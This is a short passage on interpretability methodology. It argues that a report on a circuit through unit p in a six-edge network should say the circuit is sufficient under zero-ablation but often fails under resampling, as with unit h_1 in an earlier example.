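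Disclosing the choices behind a circuit cannot make it unique, but it can show which choice made it look unique. An honest report on the route through $p$ in the six-edge network would state that the route is sufficient when the other units are set to zero, but often gives the wrong answer when the other unit is resampled, as $h_1$ alone does in the earlier network.
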